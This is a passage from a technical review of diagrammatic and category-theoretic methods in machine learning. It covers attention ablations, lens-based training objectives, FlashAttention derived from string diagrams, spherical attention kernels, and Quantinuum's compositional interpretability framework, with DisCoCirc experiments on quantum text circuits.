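Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) studied the same question on a larger scale in *Deconstructing Attention* and got more mixed results. They trained language models of about 500 million parameters on up to 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with sequences of 2,048 tokens. They relaxed one feature of attention at a time and kept the number of parameters the same.

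| Change to attention | Result with the change in every layer |
|---|---|
| No exchange between positions | Near chance on most tests of language understanding |
| Each query multiplies only the key at its own position | 39.3% average accuracy, against 39.9% for guessing |
| Quadratic approximation of the exponential | Best of the variants, but perplexity on WikiText 8.8 higher than standard attention |
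| Queries and keys from one fixed sequence, whatever the input | Over 92% of standard attention's average accuracy |
| Queries and keys from the original word vectors, without context | Over 92%, and better than fixed sequences, especially at predicting a passage's last word |

The second row counts against the idea that any exchange of data will do. That variant still averages values across positions, but it never compares one position with another, and it performed no better than guessing. The third row shows a cost from changing the form that Penn Treebank did not reveal. The quadratic approximation is a kind of linear attention, since 1 + x + x²/2 can be written as a dot product of finite feature lists. (Those lists are long. For vectors of length 64 they have 1 + 64 + 64² = 4,161 entries, so at 4,096 positions the regrouping would save nothing.)

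The fourth row supports Khatri and colleagues' doubts about the tutorials. If the weights are the same for every text, no query can pick out the words relevant to a particular text, yet the models kept most of their accuracy. The 92% figure makes this result look stronger than it is, though, because guessing alone gives 39.9%.

Xue and colleagues also trained hybrids, in which altered layers alternate with standard ones. Variants that had failed on their own worked well in hybrids, and the hybrids often matched or beat models with standard attention throughout. A designer may therefore need standard attention in only some layers.

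The results for tropical attention and for Mohsenvand's hard counts suggest that performance on inputs unlike the training data can depend more on the form.

These comparisons do not show that an explanation of a particular transformer is false. Two networks can reach the same score through different computations, and a trained softmax model may well use its queries and keys as a tutorial describes. Checking this would require examining the trained model, which Khatri and colleagues did not attempt.

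### Training objectives as diagrams

A companion paper, *A Pattern Language for Machine Learning Tasks* (Fan, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024), applies similar diagrams to what networks learn. It defines a task as one or more equations between composites of networks. For an autoencoder, the equation is dec(enc(x)) = x, meaning that decoding the compressed data should return the original. To turn a task into a training objective, the designer chooses how to measure the distance between the two sides of each equation and minimises a weighted sum of those distances.

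Their main example is the manipulator, which edits one attribute of an image or text and leaves the rest alone. It has two functions: get reads the attribute, and put changes the data to have a given attribute. For data x with attribute a, and any target attribute b, training aims at four equations:

- get(x) = a. Given a red circle, get returns red.
- get(put(x, b)) = b. After an edit to blue, get returns blue.
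- put(x, get(x)) = x. Setting a red circle to red changes nothing.
- put(put(x, b), get(x)) = x. Changing the circle to blue and back to red restores the original.

Such equations come from database theory, where a user edits a partial view of some data and the system must update the full data to match. Pairs of functions that satisfy them are called lenses, and the parametric lenses of 2021 are a related structure. If `get` is an existing classifier, training `put` to satisfy the equations with it produces an editor for the classifier's inputs.

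Fan and colleagues systematically look for loopholes that the equations leave. For example, an editor could change the colour and also turn the picture upside down. If get ignores orientation, all four equations still hold, because the second edit undoes the first flip. A fifth equation, put(put(x, b), c) = put(x, c), rules this out, because the left side flips the picture twice and the right side only once. An editor could also make get return the wrong answer by adding a red circle beside a blue square. To prevent this, the researchers propose a discriminator, a network that learns to detect edited images.

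They prove that a perfectly trained manipulator with both additions would also solve the task of CycleGAN, the image translation system that Gavranović generalised in 2019. A perfectly trained CycleGAN, however, could still flip its images. The theorem doesn't cover imperfect training, and the researchers found the full version less stable. Their image experiments used the fifth equation but no discriminator.

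On synthetic pictures of simple shapes, the manipulator changed the colour or the shape and preserved the other properties. It could also produce orange and cyan after training on only red, green and blue. On handwritten digits, it turned one digit into another while keeping the slant and thickness of the strokes, although the researchers picked the published examples for their contrast in style. On photographs of faces, the researchers restricted the *put* operation to adding a vector to the compressed image. The training labels recorded only whether a person was smiling, but intermediate vectors gave intermediate smiles. The face model had only about 1.07 million parameters.

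Researchers derived this new training objective from algebraic laws, then built and tested it, so the work does more than redescribe existing methods. The image experiments don't include a quantitative comparison with CycleGAN or another image-editing method, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that none of their models is state of the art.

The text experiment included a baseline. It started from a transformer that already rewrote Yelp reviews with the opposite sentiment, and continued training with the original objective, the manipulator's equations, or both. A separate classifier found the intended sentiment in 85.7% of outputs with the original objective, 84.1% with the equations and 85.1% with both, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On IMDB film reviews, training often collapsed and *put* copied its input. Copying satisfies every equation for *put* except the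 one that requires the new attribute to appear, and the penalty for breaking that equation was too weak to make the network edit the review.

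## Deriving GPU algorithms from diagrams

Khatri and colleagues used diagrams to vary what attention computes, but diagrams can also help find a faster way to compute the same thing. In *FlashAttention on a Napkin*, Abbott and Zardini (2024) use them to work out how a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that runs most neural networks, should divide up a computation and where it should store the data. They build on neural circuit diagrams, a notation Abbott developed earlier for describing architectures.

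### The cost of moving data

A GPU has one large main memory and many processors, each with a much smaller and faster memory. NVIDIA's H100, for example, has 132 processors, and a program can use up to 227 kilobytes of shared fast memory on each. According to Abbott and Zardini, an H100 can carry out about 590 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to load one such number from main memory. They also cite estimates that computing speed triples every two years, while the speed of main memory increases only 1.6-fold.

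Attention moves a lot of data to and from main memory if a program runs it one step at a time. The program multiplies the queries by the keys and writes the scores to main memory. It reads them back to apply softmax, writes out the resulting weights, and reads those back to average the values. For 4,096 positions and vectors of length 64, the scores form a matrix of 16.8 million numbers, and the program writes or reads a matrix of this size four times. The queries, keys, values and outputs together contain only about 1 million numbers.

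In 2022, Dao, Fu and colleagues, in *FlashAttention*, argued that attention algorithms should take this traffic into account. Their algorithm computes exact attention without ever storing the full matrix. It works through the queries, keys and values in blocks small enough for fast memory. Since the second version, FlashAttention-2, the algorithm has kept a group of queries in fast memory, brought in the keys and values block by block, and written out only the finished outputs. Every group has to load all the keys and values again, so larger groups mean less traffic:

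| Method | Numbers moved (4,096 positions, length 64) |
|---|---|
| Separate steps | 68.2 million |
| Fused, groups of 128 queries | 17.3 million |
| Fused, groups of 512 queries | 4.7 million |

Abbott and Zardini report that FlashAttention gives about a sixfold speedup over standard PyTorch. Hugging Face's *FlashAttention* (2026), a community article, describes the algorithm as the default way to run attention today. But it appeared five years after the transformer, and engineers needed two more versions to make good use of newer chips. Abbott and Zardini want to replace this slow manual work with a procedure.

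### Marking memory levels on a diagram

In a neural circuit diagram, each wire is one axis of an array, so a 4,096 × 64 array is a pair of wires, and a dashed line separates one array from the next. A wire drawn past a box means that the box's operation repeats along that axis. Abbott and Zardini add colours for memory levels, with black for main memory and orange for fast memory. Wherever an array changes colour, the GPU moves it between memory levels, and the number of values moved is the product of the sizes on its wires. The algorithm needs at least enough fast memory to hold the fullest orange column.

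An engineer can then improve the algorithm by changing labels. If an operation just repeats along an axis, each processor can take a group of entries, and the engineer changes the label on the orange wire from the full size to the group size g. Attention processes each query separately, so its query axis can be split this way.

The key axis is harder, because each output combines all the keys. Here the GPU has to stream the data, which means bringing in one block at a time and updating a partial result. A function f allows streaming if there is an accumulator B such that

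f(x ⊕ y) = B(f(x), y),

where x ⊕ y is the list x followed by the list y. This is a fold, as in the position paper, except that it takes in a block of entries at each step.

Softmax followed by the weighted average allows streaming, although softmax alone does not, because it returns one weight per position and so its output grows with the text. Suppose the exponentials of three scores are 1, 3 and 4, and the corresponding values are 10, 20 and 5. After two positions, the algorithm has a weighted sum of 1·10 + 3·20 = 70 and a total weight of 4. The third position raises these to 90 and 8, and a final division gives 11.25. The algorithm never has to store the separate weights. In practice, it also tracks the largest score so far and rescales both sums when a larger one arrives, which prevents the exponentials from overflowing.

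Abbott and Zardini's fusion theorem extends this to larger algorithms. If an algorithm allows streaming along an axis, composing it with other operations or repeating it along further axes keeps it streamable, provided these changes preserve the streamed axis. A step that needs every score at once, such as dividing by their median, would violate this condition.

The derivation of attention now takes three steps. The first step takes softmax and the weighted average, which stream along the keys. The second puts the products of queries and keys before them, which is allowed because each key's score depends on no other key. The third repeats the whole computation along the queries and the entries of the value vectors. Splitting the queries into groups then gives FlashAttention.

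The labels also give the traffic. For q queries, x keys and vectors of length d, the number of values moved is

H = 2qd + 2qxd/g.

The first term covers the queries and outputs, and the second covers the keys and values, which each of the q/g groups loads in full. Fast memory must hold about 2gd numbers, so if it has room for M numbers, the formula becomes 2qd + 4qxd²/M. Doubling the fast memory therefore halves the second term. For large matrix products, the corresponding term falls only as 1/√M.

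This part of the paper rederives a known algorithm, and Abbott and Zardini say that their analysis is as detailed as the theorems in the original FlashAttention paper. They add a formula for data movement that applies to many algorithms and to chips with several memory levels. The formula implies that storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 can make attention up to four times faster when data movement is the limit, because each number takes half as long to move and twice as many fit in fast memory. The same change makes large matrix products about 2.8 times faster.

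### Predicted and measured speed on the H100

Abbott and Zardini adapt the two-level model to a real chip by expanding the diagram into a loop and assigning each step to suitable hardware. Matrix products go to tensor cores, which are built for them, and exponentials go to a much slower special function unit. They then adjust the block sizes to what the hardware accepts and check that all the variables fit.

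Abbott and Zardini apply this to a simplified H100, with 8-bit queries and keys and 16-bit values. For each thread, one pass of the loop takes 6 clock cycles for the matrix products, about 4 for the exponentials and 0.5 for adding up the results. These run on different units, so a good schedule can overlap them. If everything else runs during the matrix products, the predicted speed is 1,320 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s), which is the tensor cores' maximum for this mix of precisions. The substantive prediction is therefore that the other work can be fully overlapped. They did not test this by measuring a GPU program, or kernel.

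The measurements they discuss come from FlashAttention-3, the version that other engineers wrote for the H100:

| FlashAttention-3 | Measured TFLOP/s | Hardware maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 740 | 989 | 75% |
| 8-bit | 1,200 | 1,980 | 60% |

In their model, softmax accounts for the lost speed. If softmax takes 66% longer than the count of exponentials alone suggests, the 16-bit version should take 4/3 of the ideal time and the 8-bit version 5/3, which gives exactly 75% and 60% of the ideal speed. One assumption explains both measurements, which is encouraging, but the measurements were already public. Abbott and Zardini offer this explanation as a hypothesis for others to test, and they name the overhead of small blocks as an alternative.

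The model fits less well elsewhere. Newer 8-bit versions of FlashAttention-3 appear to use a schedule that, by the model's estimate, leaves the special function unit idle for long periods and reduces performance by at least a third. Abbott and Zardini suggest that larger blocks may have a benefit their model leaves out. They also note that their diagrams can't yet express FlashAttention-3's technique for working on tensor-core data in place, so their algorithm moves that data through shared memory and needs more variables.

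### Spherical attention

At 16-bit precision, the exponentials take half as many clock cycles as the matrix products, and at 8-bit precision they take just as many. Abbott, Kamiya and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Machine Learning Systems via Category Theory*, therefore looked for a replacement for softmax that a GPU could still stream. They proved that streaming works whenever the weight on score sᵢ has the form

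a₁(sᵢ) / b(Σⱼ a₂(sⱼ)).

The proof needs only two running sums, one for the weighted values and one for the denominator. Softmax is the case where a₁ and a₂ are exponentials and b is the identity. Spherical attention divides the scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. If the scores are 3 and −4, the weights are 0.6 and −0.8, and with values of 10 and 20 the output is 6 − 16 = −10. In the streaming version, the two sums are 30 and 9 after the first position and −50 and 25 after the second, which gives the same output, −50/√25 = −10.

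These weights can be negative, unlike softmax weights, which are always positive. Abbott and colleagues proposed using them to model gene regulatory networks, where genes raise or lower one another's activity. Each position would stand for a gene, the input would record how much of each gene appears in a cell, and the output could be the cell's type. A negative weight would mean that one gene suppresses another.

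They wrote a kernel for spherical attention and timed it on an A100, a previous-generation NVIDIA chip, using random inputs, 16-bit numbers and vectors of length 128. On long sequences it reached about 200 TFLOP/s, or 64% of the chip's maximum. It was up to 3.6 times as fast as PyTorch, which ran out of memory at the largest sizes, and came within 5% of FlashAttention-2's speed at about 41,500 positions. 99.7% of the output values were within 0.01 of a 32-bit reference, which is roughly 1% of a typical output for these inputs. They left a fuller accuracy analysis to later work. They also reported no results on gene data, so there is no evidence yet that the model learns anything about gene regulation.

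Coming close to FlashAttention-2, a heavily tuned kernel, is a good result for a small team. But removing the exponentials, which FlashAttention-2 still computes, did not produce a faster kernel overall. The predicted advantage is largest at 8 bits, which the team did not test. *FlashAttention-4* (2026) addresses the same bottleneck on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips by computing some exponentials in software and the rest on the special function unit. It reaches 71% of the hardware's maximum.

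Spherical attention also has a shortcut that makes the kernel largely unnecessary. With no exponential between the two matrix products, the regrouping behind linear attention applies exactly, apart from rounding. If K and V hold the keys and values, the output for a query q (written as a row) is

q(KᵀV) / √(q(KᵀK)qᵀ).

Both KᵀV and KᵀK are 128 × 128 matrices that all the queries can share. Computing them first takes about 160 times fewer multiplications than the kernel's order at 41,472 positions, one of the lengths tested. The streaming theorem is correct, but it only concerns how to run the quadratic version efficiently.

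### A formal language and software for arrays

The 2024 diagrams were drawn for people to read. Automating the method requires a data structure with the same content, which is the subject of *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (Abbott and Zardini, 2026). The paper mainly addresses broadcasting, the extension of an operation along additional axes. Applying softmax to a square matrix gives a result of the same shape whether it runs along the rows or the columns, so a programmer can't detect the wrong choice of axis from the shapes alone.

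Abbott and Zardini define two categories. In the axis-stride category, the objects are lists of axes, where an axis of size n is the set of positions 0 to n − 1. The arrows are maps between positions that use only multiplication by fixed whole numbers and addition. For example, the map from p to (p, p) picks out the diagonal of a matrix, and the map from (i, k) to i + k collects the overlapping windows that a convolution uses.

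In the array-broadcasted category, the objects are arrays of some type of data, and the arrows include operations repeated along axes and rearrangements by the index maps just described. A naturality equation relates the repeated operations to the rearrangements. For example, doubling every entry of a 3 × 3 matrix and then taking the diagonal gives the same result as taking the diagonal first, but takes nine multiplications instead of three. An optimiser could use such equations to find versions of an algorithm that need less computation.

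The equation can fail for random operations. Dropout, for example, is a training technique that sets random entries to zero. Applying it before copying an array gives identical copies, but copying the array first and applying dropout to each copy separately gives different ones. Abbott and Zardini therefore build their arrays over a category of random functions, where only some of the rearrangements obey naturality. They add learned weights using Para.

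Abbott and Zardini implemented the framework in two packages, pyncd in Python and tsncd in TypeScript. In pyncd, a user builds attention by joining four components, and the software matches their axes and lists the sizes still undecided. Once the user sets these, for example to 8 heads with vectors of length 128, pyncd can compile the result into a PyTorch module. Abbott and Zardini gave this module and a handwritten one the same weights and ran both on a batch of 8 random sequences of 16 positions. The outputs were identical, as a correct translation requires.

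The TypeScript package draws the diagrams, and Abbott and Zardini used it to draw the whole architecture of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. The Python package can also convert a model into a hypergraph, which removes differences that affect only a diagram's layout. This makes general rewriting rules easier to apply.

### Category theory or a good cost model?

Abbott and Zardini argue that speed on a GPU depends on running operations in parallel, and that parallelism depends on how those operations are composed. They compare the role of category theory here to that of group theory in physics, where symmetry is the central property. A categorical description of a model can be turned into a drawing, a PyTorch program or, eventually, an estimate of the hardware resources the model needs. Rules already proved for categories also apply to the description. Abbott and Zardini find earlier notations,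 including one that names the axes of each array, inadequate because these clarify an architecture but offer no tools for analysing it.

The 2024 results depend little on that machinery. Abbott and Zardini write that the diagrams have a category-theoretic description that is "not covered in this paper". The derivation relies on splitting functions into blocks, and the predictions come from counting transfers and clock cycles. Dao and colleagues had already found the algorithm without the diagrams. The programming tutorial *Learning FlashAttention the Hard Way — Part 2* (Trifonov, 2026) uses ordinary algebra to explain attention as an associative operation that carries three quantities from block to block.

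The spherical attention kernel also depends on hardware details that the diagrams leave out. An A100 divides its shared memory into 32 banks, and reading rows of 128 numbers in the required pattern would use only 8 of them, cutting throughput by 75%. The programmers avoided this by padding each row to 136 numbers. Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot yet represent this optimisation, but they think an extended version could.

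So far, most of the practical benefit seems to come from the cost model. The diagrams make that model easier to apply because they show an engineer the data transfers and which axes can be split. The formal categories came later, and neither the H100 analysis nor the spherical attention kernel needed them.

Other researchers have taken some interest in the approach. Abbott and Zardini worked on spherical attention with people from the company SyntheticGestalt and from Nagoya University, including Maruyama, who had worked on category-equivariant networks. Abbott and Zardini also cite Colfax Research's 2025 categorical account of CuTe layouts, a system for arranging arrays in GPU memory.

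Software that takes a new architecture and produces a fast kernel without an expert's help would be better evidence for the categorical part. Abbott and Zardini call automatic kernel derivation the most valuable feature they could add, but leave it to future work.

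## Quantinuum's definition of an interpretable model

Abbott and Zardini's diagrams specify what a network computes and help to predict how fast it will run, but they don't assign meanings to the numbers on the wires. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the company Quantinuum, uses string diagrams to define what such a meaning would be. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make the decisions of machine learning systems understandable to people. The paper describes many kinds of model in one diagram language, defines what it takes to interpret a model, and proposes three kinds of explanation that an interpreted diagram can support.

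### Why a quantum computing company works on this

Engineers already draw quantum programs as diagrams in which each wire is a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, and each box is an operation on one or more qubits. In 2004, Samson Abramsky and Bob Coecke, one of Tull's co-authors, used category theory to describe quantum processes. The same string diagram can describe a neural network, a set of probability tables or a quantum circuit, because it doesn't specify what its wires carry.

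Tull and colleagues argue that studying the interpretability of quantum AI will require a framework that covers both classical and quantum models, because people will want to compare the two and because quantum models already come as circuit diagrams. These reasons support only the weaker claim that a shared framework would be convenient. Tull and colleagues also acknowledge that whether quantum AI models are useful is still an open question. Quantinuum has a more direct interest too, since *Quantum Algorithms for Compositional Text Processing* (Laakkonen, Meichanetzidis and Coecke, 2024) proposes efficient quantum algorithms for several language tasks based on diagrams of texts.

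Arguments that split a wire in two apply only to classical models. Splitting a wire means copying what it carries, which a program can do with ordinary data, but no operation can copy an unknown quantum state.

### The definition

A compositional model has three components:

- The structure category contains every diagram that one can build from a chosen list of wires and boxes. The list may include equations, which declare certain diagrams equal.
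- The semantics category contains the concrete things that wires and boxes can stand for, such as spaces of numbers and the functions between them, or quantum systems and the operations on them.
- A functor from the structure category to the semantics category assigns a space to each wire and a process to each box, in a way that respects the equations.

The small network with wires In, Hidden and Out is a compositional model in this sense. Tull and colleagues note that the definition is standard in categorical logic and dates back to William Lawvere's 1963 work.

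Tull and colleagues add the interpretation, which attaches human concepts to a compositional model. The abstract interpretation names wires and boxes, for example by labelling a wire "brightness". The concrete interpretation gives meaning to particular values and functions, so that 0 on that wire means dark and 1 means bright. A value's meaning depends on its wire, since 0.5 could be a brightness on one wire and a size on another. Either interpretation may leave things out, but the two must agree wherever they overlap. A model is compositionally interpretable if the abstract interpretation covers every wire and box. Tull and colleagues consider it more useful if the concrete interpretation also covers the values on the wires.

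The definition doesn't specify which terms count as human-friendly, and Tull and colleagues leave that to whoever needs the explanation. A more serious gap is that the abstract interpretation depends only on the diagram. If someone replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers, a wire labelled "brightness" would keep its label, even though its values no longer related to brightness. The concrete interpretation refers to actual values and functions, but the definition includes no test of whether their assigned meanings are correct. Evidence for an interpretation therefore has to come from how people built the model or from experiments on it.

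### A decision tree with a complete interpretation

For a decision tree, the way people built it is enough evidence. Tull and colleagues adapt an example that predicts how many bicycles people will rent in a day. The first test is whether at most 400 days have passed since the start of 2011. If so, the next test is whether at most 100 have passed. If more than 400 have passed, the next test is whether the temperature is at least 11 °C. Suppose the four possible predictions, in order, are 1,800, 3,200, 5,900 and 4,100 rentals.

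In the string diagram, each question box receives the day's data x and a true-or-false flag b, which is true if the tree has reached that question. For a question Q, the box has two output wires that both carry x, with the flag "b and Q(x)" on the Yes wire and "b and not Q(x)" on the No wire. Each of the four final boxes returns its prediction if its flag is true and 0 otherwise, and a last box adds the results.

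On day 600, at 15 °C, the flag starts as true. The 400-day question outputs false on its Yes wire and true on its No wire. The 100-day question receives false, so both of its outputs are false. The temperature question receives true and outputs true on its Yes wire and false on its No wire. The sum is 0 + 0 + 5,900 + 0 = 5,900.

The structure category consists of all diagrams built from these boxes. The semantics category is the category of sets and functions. The functor sends the temperature box, for example, to the function just described, with Q(x) as "the temperature is at least 11". The box's abstract interpretation is the question "Is it at least 11 °C?". Under the concrete interpretation of the data wires, the number 15 means 15 °C and a true flag means "the tree has reached this point". The interpretation is complete, and it is correct because each box computes exactly what its label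 describes.

A decision tree with a million questions would also count as interpretable under this definition. XAI researchers usually call a tree interpretable only if it is small, but Tull and colleagues treat size as a matter of simplicity, which they separate from interpretability. They suggest that people could use software to trace decisions through a large tree.

### A transformer with most of its interpretation missing

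Tull and colleagues also draw a simplified transformer, in which word vectors pass through several attention heads and a small feed-forward network. As a compositional model the transformer is complete, since the functor assigns a space to every wire and a function to every box. Its interpretation is mostly empty:

| Part of the transformer | What the functor assigns | Abstract interpretation | Concrete interpretation |
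|---|---|---|---|
| Input wires | Labels from a fixed vocabulary | Word | Each label stands for a particular word |
| Embedded words | Vectors | None | None |
| Queries, keys and values | Vectors | None | None |
| Matrices in each attention head | Learned linear maps | None | None |
| Feed-forward network | Learned function | None | None |

Calling a wire "query" describes its place in the calculation but doesn't explain what the numbers on it represent. Even the first row slightly overstates interpretability, because real language models split text into tokens, some of which are word fragments with no clear meaning.

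Publishing the weights would not fill in the table, because a model's workings can be available and still make no sense to people. Tull and colleagues call such a model opaque, and they call a model whose workings are secret a black box. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to fill in the missing entries after training. In their rotation study, for example, Santos-Escriche and colleagues explained part of a small transformer's attention in geometric terms. Tull and colleagues mention evidence that individual attention heads sometimes pick up grammatical features, but they doubt that mechanistic interpretability can explain a whole network. They argue that there is no reason for a network to use the same concepts as people, and that training methods such as dropout encourage it to spread information across many units. These arguments concern what training rewards and don't measure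 how much of a particular network people can explain.

The framework thus identifies what is missing from an explanation of a transformer but offers no way to find it. Tull and colleagues call learning interpretable structure from raw data "a holy grail for structured AI" and leave it to future work. In the meantime, they suggest either avoiding opaque models when the stakes are high or requiring only that an opaque model behave approximately like a readable one, an idea known as causal abstraction.

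### Choosing a readable model instead

For decisions about bail, loans or medical treatment, Tull and colleagues follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that the cost of building a readable model for the specific problem is worth paying. Their main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether a person will reoffend. Rudin reports that the following list of rules performs equally well at predicting an arrest within two years:

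1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is a good argument against using a secret formula, but weaker evidence about neural networks. Tull and colleagues call COMPAS a deep neural network, but it is a risk score based on a questionnaire and criminal records, so matching it doesn't show that simple rules can match deep learning. Rudin's broader claim, that readable models often perform about as well as complex ones, applies mainly to data whose features already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of offences. With pixels or running text, someone first has to find the meaningful features.

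A readable model can also be wrong about the world. Tull and colleagues discuss a bank whose lending model uses the number of pets an applicant has. The bank tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with two pets and a salary £5,000 higher. This explanation is true of the model, but getting two pets would not make anyone more likely to repay. With a readable model, the bank's staff could at least see the rule about pets and remove it, which is an advantage over an opaque model.

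The recommendation is therefore sound for tables of meaningful data where a readable model has matched the alternatives. It is of little use to someone who uses a transformer to process free text. For such tasks, Tull and colleagues would need readable models that can process language, and their main candidate is the text circuits discussed below.

### Three kinds of explanation

Tull and colleagues illustrate the benefits of readable structure with small invented examples, such as the story "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire". Its diagram has a wire for each person. A box for "hired" acts on Alice's and Bob's wires, and then a box for "spoke to" acts on Alice's and Claire's.

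No-influence arguments use only the wiring of the diagram. Let a, b and c be the initial states of Alice, Bob and Claire. The first box turns (a, b) into (a′, b′), and the second turns (a′, c) into (a″, c′). Bob's final state, b′, depends on a and b but not on c, because no path in the diagram leads from the start of Claire's wire to the end of Bob's. The argument requires that running a box and discarding all its outputs is the same as never running it, which is true of ordinary functions. When this condition is met, the argument holds for every input and every choice of weights.

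That is a strong guarantee, but it only rules influences out. A path from one wire to another means that the first may influence the second. In a fully connected network, every input has a path to every output, so the wiring rules out nothing. (The mask in a language model does provide one such guarantee, because it prevents later words from influencing the processing of earlier ones.) Ruling out an influence can also be a drawback. If Alice tells Claire that Bob's contract was never valid, this model cannot update Bob's state.

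In diagram surgery, a researcher replaces part of a diagram and compares the results. Suppose the model answers yes to "Is Bob employed?". The researcher replaces the "hired" box with "fired" and asks again. If the answer changes to no, the verb made the difference in this case. The test alone guarantees nothing about other stories, but the no-influence argument extends its result to every continuation in which no later box touches Bob's wire, because his final state is b′ in all of them.

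Surgery is possible on any model, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability routinely replace values inside transformers. Tull and colleagues count surgery as an explanation only if the old and new parts both have a meaning, as in replacing "hired" with "fired". Replacing one uninterpreted vector with another shows only that the vector affects the output.

Rewrite explanations are the most ambitious of the three. They prove an answer from equations between meaningful pieces of a diagram. Consider a text that puts Bob in the kitchen and Claire in the garden, adds that Alice follows Bob, and then asks where Alice is. Suppose a model satisfies two equations:

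- Asking where X is after "X follows Y" gives the same answer as asking where Y is.
- Asking where Y is after "Y is in Z" gives the answer Z.

The first equation turns the question about Alice into a question about Bob. Claire's part of the diagram isn't connected to that question, so it drops out. The second equation then gives the answer, the kitchen. If both equations hold exactly, the model must answer correctly for every text they cover, including texts much longer than any in its training data.

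This kind of argument depends on the model's structure as well as on facts about its behaviour. Suppose a black-box model treats an employed homeowner as "reliable" and also grants loans to applicants described as "reliable". It doesn't follow that the model will grant a loan to an employed homeowner, because it might process the longer description differently. The conclusion does follow for a recurrent network if reading "employed homeowner" leaves it in nearly the same state as reading "reliable", because a later question about the loan will then get nearly the same response.

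A trained network will rarely satisfy such equations exactly, so each replacement can introduce an error. If each replacement changes the result by at most ε, and the surrounding boxes don't magnify differences, then n replacements change it by at most nε. With ε = 0.01, thirty replacements could change the result by up to 0.3. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown rewrite explanations to be useful in practice, except for models such as decision trees, where they amount to tracing the input through the rules.

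### Text circuits trained on short stories

The best evidence so far comes from DisCoCirc, a framework that turns a text into a circuit according to its grammar. Each person or thing in the text gets a wire, and each verb is a box on the wires of those it involves. Sentences run down the page in reading order. The same word always uses the same learned box, so the designer can build a circuit for a new text from trained boxes. DisCoCirc fits the definition of a compositionally interpretable model by design, because every wire stands for a person or thing and every box for a word. Experiments have to test whether a box has learned its word's meaning.

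In *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024) trained a quantum version to answer questions about people walking. A typical story is "Bob walks north. Alice walks south. Bob turns around. Alice follows Bob", and the question is always whether two of the people are going in the same direction. The model represents each person with one qubit. It compares the two people's qubits with two learned states, one for "yes" and one for "no", and gives the answer whose state matches more closely.

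The researchers trained on stories with at most eight people and tested on longer ones. They ran small circuits on an ordinary computer and some of the larger ones on H1-1, a Quantinuum machine with 20 qubits.

| | Two directions | Four directions |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 5 | 9 |
| Training stories | About 390 | 874 |
| Exact simulation, up to 20 people | 100% accuracy | No significant decline with size |
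| Larger tests | 369 stories with 9 to 30 people on H1-1, no significant decline | Noisy simulation with 21 to 30 people, below chance at some sizes |
| Transformer, LSTM and GPT-4 on the longer stories | About chance | About chance |

The researchers used the simulated stories of up to 20 people to choose between trained models, so the 100% is not from an untouched test set. But in a separate check, four of five models for the two-directional task generalised perfectly. The researchers attribute the weak results with four directions and more than 20 people to small samples.

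The comparison with the classical models is much less informative than the table suggests, and Duneau and colleagues write that there is "no fair direct comparison". A parser gave DisCoCirc the wiring of each story, while the transformer and the LSTM had to learn from a few hundred examples which words referred to whom. DisCoCirc also replaced every name with "person", whereas names made up about 60% of the classical models' vocabulary. The researchers built some facts about the verbs into DisCoCirc, for example that going in the opposite direction to someone means following them and then turning around. GPT-4, which they tested in early 2024, is far weaker than current language models.

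Once the wiring is known, the two-directional task is also very easy. Duneau and colleagues wrote a perfect solution by hand, in which each person has one of two values, turning around flips that value, and following someone copies that person's value. An ordinary computer could run this with one bit per person. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of giving a model the right structure, but not a benefit from using qubits.

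*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) provides a better-matched comparison by building DisCoCirc models from classical neural networks as well as from quantum circuits. It tests them on four aspects of compositionality, whereas the 2024 experiment tested only whether models could handle longer texts. It also interprets one trained model by examining its components.

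### Inside the trained circuits

Duneau and colleagues could examine the learned boxes one at a time, because each acts on only one or two people. The state of a single qubit corresponds to a point on or inside a sphere, and a measurement can reliably distinguish two states only if they are at opposite poles.

The two-directional model learned something close to the handwritten solution. North and south settled near opposite poles of the sphere, and the box for "turns around" was close to a half-turn. The box for "follows" moved the first person to the second person's direction, largely regardless of the first person's original direction, and applying it twice had almost the same effect as applying it once. The states for the two answers tested whether the two directions matched.

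The half-turn was slightly off, though. Thirty turns should leave a person facing the original way, but in the trained model they had roughly the effect of a single turn, which implies an error of about 6 degrees per turn. After 15 turns in a row, the error reaches 90 degrees, and the model is as likely to be wrong as right. A "follows" box clears the error if it comes soon enough, because it pushes the state back towards the nearest pole. The flaw did not show up in the accuracy figures, and the researchers found it by inspecting the box for the turn.

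This model also illustrates the weakness of approximate rewriting. The equation "turning around twice changes nothing" looks nearly true of it, since the error is only about 12 degrees. Applying the equation 15 times would lead to the conclusion that thirty turns change nothing, but by then the error has grown to about 180 degrees, so the model's result points in the opposite direction.

The four-directional model had a more basic problem. A single qubit can represent only two fully distinguishable directions, and the handwritten solution for four uses two qubits per person. The trained model instead placed north close to west and south close to east, so it tended to get the answer wrong when one person was heading north and the other west, or one south and the other east. If Bob turns left and Alice then follows him, the result should be the same as if Alice follows him and both then turn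 left, but this equation failed clearly in the trained model.

The model still scored well because few of the stories ended with the two people heading at right angles to each other. The researchers had included many interactions between people to make the stories densely connected, and those interactions leave people heading in the same or opposite directions. They had not intended this bias and discovered it while trying to explain the model's behaviour.

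They checked their explanation by adding a sentence to the end of each story. Accuracy rose to 100% when the added sentence had one person in the question follow the other or go in the opposite direction. This fits the explanation, because both actions set the relation between the two people regardless of what came before. Adding a left or right turn lowered accuracy, since it put many pairs at right angles. Adding "turns around" made little difference overall.

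This is new knowledge about a trained model. The explanation could have been false, and the added sentences tested it. Part of the finding did not need the diagrams, since the researchers also compiled a table of errors by final direction that shows the same failures. Inspecting the boxes showed why the model failed and revealed the drift in "turns around". The diagrams made this easier by guaranteeing that the behaviour of a few small boxes determines how the model behaves on every story.

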